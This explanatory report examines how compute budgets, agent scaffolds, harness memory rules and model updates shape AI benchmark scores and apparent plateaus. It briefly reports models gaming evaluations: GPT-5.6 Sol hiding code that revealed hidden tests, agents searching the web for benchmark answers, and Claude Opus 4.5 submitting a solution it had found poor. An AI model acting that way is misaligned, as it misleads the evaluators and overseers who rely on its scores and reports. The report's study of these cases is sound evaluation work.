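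In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which allows a partial comparison. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said that this model had less test-time compute available than the preview and was not directly trained on the puzzles. The 36-point gain from GPT-4o to 41% therefore came mainly from general training to reason and the reasoning that this training made useful. The 35-point gap between 41% and the preview's 75.7% combines the effects of extra computation, practice on the puzzles and other differences between the two models, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

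A technical limit can also distort a comparison of computation budgets. At the high setting, the released o3 returned only 37 of 100 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard instead of counting the missing answers as wrong, which would have given a score of about 30%, lower than at the low setting.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, about the same as the two human testers. ARC Prize considered the model competitive with earlier leaders at slightly higher cost. The model's score was identical at its two highest reasoning settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as reasoning time increases, and ARC-AGI-1 left hardly any room to improve. The flat scores from 2020 to 2024 reflected a real limit of models that answered without extended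 reasoning or search, but they were a poor guide to what language models could do with both.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic scale implies

Scores often follow a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the computation used, C:

score = a + b · log10(C)

The slope b is the number of points the score gains from each tenfold increase in computation. If b is 10 and a model scores 50%, reaching 60% takes ten times the computation, 70% a hundred times and 80% a thousand times. The line cannot continue forever because the score has a maximum.

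The formula for repeated attempts helps explain this shape. With k attempts, a model solves most problems where p is well above 1/k and few where p is well below 1/k. If a test has about as many problems with p between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of solved problems.

Giving the same model a larger computation budget can make a plateau disappear, but rising budgets can also be the only reason a score rises. If testers used ten times as much computation each year as the year before on the model in this example, its score would rise by ten points a year even if the model stayed the same. Progress would then appear to stop when they could no longer afford the next increase. If a chart does not record the budget, readers cannot tell whether scores rose because of larger budgets or better models.

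The amount of computation, C, equals the money spent divided by the price of computation, so a fall in the price of tokens has the same effect as a rise in spending. A fixed dollar budget buys more computation each year if prices fall.

### Plateaus that depend on the token budget

The clearest recent evidence comes from tests of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests AISI ran with the security company Irregular, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released since November 2025 benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, whereas earlier models had often levelled off quickly, which made larger budgets seem wasteful. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of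 AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These attempts cost about $10 each on average, and none cost as much as $60. AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates and that METR's results suggested the pattern might not hold for all software tasks.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

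A small token budget can create a plateau, because longer tasks need more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. If the same ratio applied to other tasks, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would prevent models from finishing any task that takes an expert more than about an hour and 40 minutes. The measured time horizon would stall near that point even if models improved at longer tasks, unless they also learned to complete them with fewer tokens.

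The effect varies greatly between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside cybersecurity, with larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. The last column of the table converts the average gains into points per tenfold increase in budget to make the tests comparable.

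| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
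| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only a few points, but that gain was large for a budget increase of little more than a third. All six models were still improving at the budget limit. HealthBench scores stayed flat over a 600-fold increase, which is much stronger evidence that this method could not raise scores further there. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

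The reason a run ended also helps to interpret a plateau. When models got no feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. More tokens would not have helped those runs, though a fresh start or different tools might have. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up the whole budget.

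McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of up to 999 submissions in a run was correct, so their scores are a form of coverage. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it was not. Someone who asks an expert question and cannot check the answer should not expect the larger gain.

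They also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the shorter runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, again counting a question as solved if any run answered it correctly. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Testers can therefore underestimate these models, even with a large total budget, if they divide it into attempts that are too short.

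### Whether rising costs will limit progress

If higher scores require ever more computation per answer, progress may slow when users stop paying for the extra computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer.

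They then estimated how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the adjustment cut the yearly gain in log odds from 1.30 to 0.68. A model scoring 50% would reach 79% after a year without the adjustment and 66% with it. The adjustment made less difference on a mathematics test (2.6 to 2.2) and on SWE-bench Verified (1.10 to 0.89), although the SWE-bench result is based on only 13 data points.

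Gundlach and colleagues report that progress on GPQA-Diamond had plateaued among models below a fixed cost, while the best score at any cost kept rising. This is the reverse of the AISI results, since here the plateau appears only when costs are limited. But the adjusted estimate, which covers the whole period, still shows clear improvement at constant cost, so it is safer to conclude that progress slowed recently than that it stopped. Test-time compute explains only part of the higher costs, which also reflect larger models and the prices companies chose to charge.

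The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more pessimistic argument, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises and disputes. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs, which add a cost every time a model runs, while training is a one-time cost. He also argues that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more computation at answering time raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord assumed that each multiplication of computation gave half as large a gain in reinforcement learning as at answering time, and concluded that matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

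Epoch AI accepts much of the first point but doubts the estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis, the charts contained few data points, and better training methods can make the slope steeper. The estimate is also sensitive to rounding, since with the scores as given, a 60-point gain would take about 4,000 times more training rather than 10,000 times.

Epoch AI's main reply is that high costs don't last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. This agrees with the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, but both rely on benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that small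 models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and are more brittle elsewhere, so the savings on real work may be smaller.

Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that a given ability will stay expensive, but they do less to address Ord's concern about new abilities. The next advance may again need far more computation than most users can pay for, even as last year's best result becomes affordable.

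Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. People also charge more for a week of work than for an hour. In a related article, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would charge, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If that is right, rising costs per task are not yet a sign that progress in time horizons is becoming unaffordable. A chart that limits spending per task to a fixed dollar amount could still flatten, because the longest tasks would exceed the limit, even while a chart that sets the limit at a fixed share of the human cost kept rising.

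Prices may also stop falling for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that if demand keeps growing as it has, a shortage of computing capacity is likely and would raise the price of the most capable systems. Testers with a fixed dollar budget would then buy fewer tokens, so an unchanged model could score lower than it did the year before.

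## How agent scaffolds change scores

The same model can also score much higher per token in one scaffold (some sources call it a harness) than in another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly three times as high while writing a sixth as many tokens after OpenAI changed what the scaffold let the model retain from one move to the next.

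### The parts of a scaffold

Every agent scaffold runs the model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as running a command. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text the model reads and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. Without this loop, the model has to write a whole program without seeing whether it runs, whereas with it the model can read the error message and fix the fault.

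ReAct, a common design, is little more than this loop. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) contrasts it with Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold that METR developed. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. This makes a single mistake less likely to ruin a run, but each step takes many more model calls.

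A scaffold also manages context, the text the model can see at once. Context has a maximum length, which long tasks exceed. The simplest remedy is to delete the oldest messages, but the model may then repeat an experiment because it can no longer see the result. Another is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. This preserves the main findings, although a poor summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Designers must also decide whether to keep a reasoning model's private working between actions. If they discard it, the model has to work out its plan again at every step.

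Retries deal with faults outside the model, such as a server that fails to respond. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) warns that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes a model look weaker than it is. Self-checks, such as running tests before submitting, catch the model's own mistakes, but they help only if the model acts on what it finds. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

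Submission rules determine what counts as an answer. METR had to rescore some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction led some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold correct answers.

Looser rules can let a model cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither number robust, and believes the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

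### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score compares an agent's number of actions with that baseline, so an agent that completes a level after much trial and error gets less credit than one that needs few actions.

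In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI examined the game records and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes about them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

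OpenAI was defending its own product, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next flagship model on unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

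| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

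ARC Prize compares models by their Standard results because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter uses features that each company built for its own models, so comparing two companies' results would also reflect differences in their memory systems. ARC Prize also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, which supply all the information needed.

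OpenAI argues for the other harness on the grounds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The human baseline supports this argument to some extent, because the players could remember their thinking between moves, although they had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

The Standard score measures both how well a model learns the games and how well it writes notes to replace lost reasoning. Astra did much worse when it needed both skills than when it only had to learn the games. If capability means what a model can do under good conditions, 99.9% is the better estimate of Astra's capability on these games, while 62.7% is better for ranking it against other companies' models. ARC Prize cautions that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra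 is a general intelligence.

Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The two models differ by 55 points in the Standard harness, and the other 37 points of the 92-point gap came from giving Astra the Provider Adapter. This split depends on which change is counted first, since Sol had already gained 25 points on the public games from the same kind of harness change. Astra was a large advance over Sol, but the comparison exaggerated how much of the rise came from the model.

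Other developers have also claimed large gains. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent harness, reports its own figure of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. If ARC Prize confirmed that result on unpublished games, most of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in the Standard harness would seem to come from how well each model works with that harness.

### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

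In early February 2026, a system built by one independent researcher around existing models led the verified leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of coloured-grid puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%.

Without training a new model, Land built a system that used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle by reasoning in text, working from images or writing programs. If the early candidates agreed, the system stopped without running the more expensive methods. Otherwise, three language models acting as judges each read all the candidates' reasoning side by side and picked their top two. A first choice earned two points and a second choice earned one. The system submitted the two grids with the most points,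 since the benchmark allows two guesses.

Land reasoned that when the leading models fail to solve a puzzle, the right answer is usually not the one they give most often. A majority vote would therefore discard it, while a judge that compares the arguments might select it. On the public puzzles, the judges selected seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed, and accounted for only 13% of the cost. This suggests that the models could already produce many of the right answers but did not reliably choose them.

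The extra work did not always help. Prescriptive prompts and repeated refinement of the same answer made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. ARC Prize reports a similar result from its ARC-AGI-3 competition, where one prize-winning entry did best with all its extra components switched off.

### Comparing scaffolds under controlled conditions

Leaderboards usually mix models and scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier results for the nine benchmarks and nine models they planned to study, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of the models with the same scaffold. They built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to allow proper comparisons. Its testing software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark, so researchers can change one without rewriting the other, and it records costs and every model call.

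"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" reports 21,730 runs in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. The average was less than two dollars per run, but prices varied too much for that figure to be very informative. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

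HAL was designed to run four of its nine benchmarks with two scaffolds each, usually one built for the task and one general-purpose agent. Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that one of these scaffolds, for a customer-service test, had leaked test data to the models, so they threw out its results. They also caught agents searching the web for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. Anyone looking only at the scores would have mistaken both for good performance.

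A newer model can also break an old scaffold. OpenAI removed the stop_keyword setting from o3 and o4-mini, and several agent scaffolds that relied on it stopped working until Kapoor and colleagues repaired them. LiteLLM, a program many testers use to connect to models, at first didn't support reasoning for GPT-5. A tester who missed either problem could have concluded that the new models were no better than the old ones.

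*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five recent models. GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Starace registered predictions in advance, including that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

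The results did not support that prediction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with the plain loop, the largest gap for any model. For GPT-5.5, the gap between best and worst was only 6 points. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it fell to 14 points when Starace counted those runs as wrong answers.

Some of the 28 points may have come from the tools, because the plain loop used different web search software from the other two scaffolds. Chance alone would also produce a small gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, even if all three were equally good. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off to save money, and a scaffold's plans may help a model less if it already reasons at length.

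Agent scaffolds have had both large and small effects on coding test scores. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues that forecast progress separately for weak and strong elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial products. It compared ReAct with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex on GPT-5. The products have longer prompts and better editing tools, and their makers optimised them for their own models. METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

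METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million to check whether it had run short, and the time horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex may still have been at a disadvantage, since their makers designed them for conversations with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model tuned for Codex, might do better, but probably not twice as well. Doubling the time horizon would equal about seven months of progress at the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, so a difference too small to interest METR could still create or hide a short plateau.

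These results are compatible if a scaffold matters mainly when it removes a frequent cause of failure. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 did not preserve Sol's reasoning, and fixing that nearly tripled the score. METR's scaffolds already had a working loop, adequate tools and a large budget, so a better product had fewer problems to fix.

### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

In 2023, before companies routinely trained models to act as agents, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after training. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a scaffold, and an unaided model would need compute C′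 to reach it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues usually used published results to calculate a lower bound on a technique's gain, meaning how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain from the tools at more than 20. They put the gain from asking a model to think step by step at more than 9 on many benchmarks, and the gain from an agent scaffold at more than 10 on a programming test, though the agent cost about 80 times as much to run. Most of the techniques gave a gain above 5, but the team ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any individual estimate.

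Measuring a scaffold's benefit as the equivalent increase in training compute makes the result depend on how much compute improves scores. Suppose an unaided model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A scaffold that adds g points is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(g/b). If b is 10, a five-point improvement is equivalent to about 3.2 times the compute. If b falls to 5, the same improvement is equivalent to ten times the compute. The scaffold would seem about three times as valuable, even though it still adds five points.

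A larger problem is that models now learn to work inside scaffolds during training. The calculation requires the same model's score without the scaffold, but if a model was trained with retained reasoning, removing that reasoning handicaps it and the score is no longer a neutral baseline. The 37-point gap between Astra's two results therefore combines the benefit of a good memory system with the loss from removing one the model had learned to use. Davidson and colleagues also defined C′ as more of the original training on general text. It may be that no amount of this training would teach a model to manage tools over thousands of steps, in which case C′ has no finite value.

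The measure can still give a rough answer when someone adds a new scaffold to a finished model, if comparable models with known training compute exist. It does not suit Land's system, which combined models from two companies. It is more practical to plot score against running cost for each pairing of model and scaffold, as HAL does. METR's *Notes* list a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham of ways to compare agents as spending changes, which suggests researchers have not yet settled on a replacement.

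### False plateaus and false progress

Keeping an old scaffold can create a false plateau. If the scaffold deletes messages once the conversation reaches a certain length, every model will struggle on tasks that exceed it, and improvements in planning or reasoning may hardly affect the score. GPT-5.5's 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 could easily have been taken as evidence that language models cannot learn unfamiliar games. Sol's later results suggest that the scaffold caused much of the difficulty, though how much it held back GPT-5.5 is unknown without rerunning that model.

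The opposite mistake is to let scaffolds change and credit the models with the whole improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29-point range on SWE-bench Verified and Land's 18.7-point lead over the best single model would each look like a major new release on a chart that did not name the scaffold. People who use these systems do benefit from the gains. But a forecaster who attributes the gains to training will expect too much from the next training run, and may not expect progress to slow when easy improvements to scaffolds run out.

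Keeping two series of scores guards against both mistakes. In a fixed series, testers use the same prompts, tools, memory rules and budget for every model, so changes in the score come mostly from the models. In a best-available series, they record the highest score obtained from each model, along with the scaffold and the cost. ARC Prize now labels each ARC-AGI-3 result as Standard or Provider Adapter.

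A fixed scaffold eventually becomes unusable or unfair, and testers who replace it should run some older models in the new one so that the old and new results overlap. METR did this in January 2026, when it moved to new testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left others out partly because very old models such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the way the scaffold calls tools. A series that uses the best available scaffold for each model tends to favour the models people are currently working on. Once developers move to a new model, few try the latest scaffolds on its predecessor, so the difference between the two looks larger than it is.

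METR falls between the two. It chooses a scaffold to suit each model and fixes faults unrelated to ability, aiming for equal effort rather than identical software. Equal effort is hard to maintain. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study and less on the others. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to complete all its capability tests.

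Published research often lags behind the best available setups. In an audit cited by Starace, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 4,766 papers and found that the median paper tested systems 10.85 points below the frontier at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

If the fixed series is flat while the best-available series rises, either the old scaffold is limiting the models' scores or the newer scaffolds are producing the gains. Running an older model in the newest scaffold can show which. If the older model gains as much as the newer one, the gains come from the scaffold. If it gains much less, the newer model has abilities that the fixed series didn't show. If the fixed series rises while the best-available series is flat, newer models may be able to do on their own what a scaffold used to do for them. If both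 are flat on a test that still has plenty of valid, unsolved questions, a slowdown in the models becomes more likely.

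## When a newer or larger model scores lower

A new model sometimes scores lower than an old one tested in the same setup. Researchers have reported such reversals in larger models, in models that reason for longer and in updated versions of deployed models. Most of the documented reversals have causes unrelated to the pace of progress, though a reversal can look like stronger evidence of trouble than a plateau because the developer expected an improvement.

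### Whether the fall is larger than chance

When two models answer the same n questions, only the questions on which one succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference between them. If b is the number that only the older model answers correctly, and c the number that only the newer one does, the newer model's score is lower by (b − c) / n. The standard error of that difference is approximately

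√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the older model scores 80% on 500 questions and the newer one scores 77%. If only the older model got 30 of the questions right and only the newer one got another 15 right, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. The three-point fall is then about 2.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap that large about one time in 40. Someone who had only the two totals would have to treat them as independent. The standard error would then be 2.6 points, and they could not rule out chance. The totals would also be the same if only the older model got 75 questions right and only the newer one got another 60 right. In that case the standard error would be 2.3 points, and chance could reasonably explain the fall even to someone who had the results for each question.

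In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of the answers changed. A test of about 260 questions would be enough to distinguish a fall of that size from chance, even if every changed answer had switched between right and wrong. Someone who knew only the two accuracy scores, and not how many answers had changed, would need about 570 questions.

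The same model can give different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, the March version changed its answer on 2.8% of the questions and the June version on 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to its own test for chance variation, and notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews reports the resolution of its measurement.

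Checking many benchmarks also makes it more likely that a new model will score lower on one of them by chance. If the new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 independent tests, there is about a 37% chance that it will score more than two standard errors lower on at least one. Critics who pick out that test afterwards would be reporting a decline that isn't real.

### Larger models

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger or train on more data. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not design tasks around those models' quirks. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for the second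 prizes or the $100,000 grand prize.

One winning task asked models to repeat sentences exactly, including any spelling mistakes. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned more strongly what normal text looks like, and that this outweighed the instruction. They attribute other failures to imitation of bad reasoning in the training data, to misleading examples in the prompt, or to an easier task that the models confused with the real one. One task of this last kind consisted of ordinary quiz questions with "not" inserted.

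That quiz also helps explain why a falling curve can turn upward again. A very small model can handle neither the question nor the "not", so it guesses. A somewhat larger model can answer the original question but overlooks the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A model that can also handle the "not" should do better than both. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, reports this kind of recovery on six of the 11 winning tasks for Google's larger PaLM models. With one worked example in the prompt, scores that had still been falling with model size also recovered or became flat.

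Someone who extrapolated the original curves would therefore have been wrong about most of the tasks. Extrapolating an early improvement can also be wrong. On a task that tested whether models ignore instructions hidden in a text, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

Later models still show the effect on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested for it on ordinary benchmarks, using open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models did worse on 3.9% of the questions in a science and mathematics set and on 11.3% of those in a reading test. On the affected questions, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%.

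The researchers probably overestimated those gaps, because they measured them on problems where larger models had done worse. Larger models will have done worse on some of them by chance, and a fresh run on the same problems would show how much of the gap remains. Requiring short answers, the partial remedy the title refers to, reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models could solve at least some of the problems they had been getting wrong. Because these problems are a small minority, overall scores can keep rising with size.

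### Longer reasoning

The same model can also do worse when it reasons for longer. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored lower at the low reasoning setting than with no reasoning. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons on agent tasks.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to produce this effect and tested nine reasoning models on them. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many there are, so the right answer is always two. The researchers inserted one to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of code between the description and the question.

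Researchers varied the length of reasoning in two experiments. In one, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they left the length to the model, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with the probability statements when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five probability statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy with the code improved as it reasoned longer.

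R1's accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers did not set the length of its reasoning. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a mistake may come first and lead the model to write more in an attempt to correct it. The evidence from Opus 4 is stronger because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, and very little on the tasks from McKenzie's contest. Larger size and longer reasoning therefore seem to cause failures for different reasons. On a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning made some models shift from sensible assumptions to irrelevant features of the data, but showing them a few worked examples mostly corrected this.

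A more recent case comes from BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 challenged the premise about 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, did so about 35% of the time. The benchmark's creator suggests that reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. That may be right, but the gap could also be due to chance, since with 100 questions it is about one and a half standard errors if only the totals are compared.

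When a model scores lower at its highest reasoning setting, a user can usually avoid the drop by choosing a lower setting. The model's best score across all settings doesn't fall. But a tester who runs every model only at its maximum setting may underestimate some of them, and extra reasoning will not improve results on every task.

### Updates to a deployed model

Companies also change models that people are already using. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March 2023 model was right 97.6% of the time, and the June model was right 2.4% of the time. The result spread quickly because many users already believed GPT-4 had become worse.

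Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering yes and zero by always answering no. When they tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Neither usually did the divisions needed to check. They concluded that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

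Chen and colleagues later added composite (non-prime) numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If half the numbers were composite and the results on primes stayed the same, the March version recognised about 70% of the composites, which is much better than always guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30, so their composites were probably harder to recognise, and the March version may have been able to spot the easier ones in Chen and colleagues' test.

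A second number puzzle shows more clearly that the June version had mostly stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. With it, the March version scored 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. On the prime number questions, the average response shrank from 821 characters in March to fewer than four in June.

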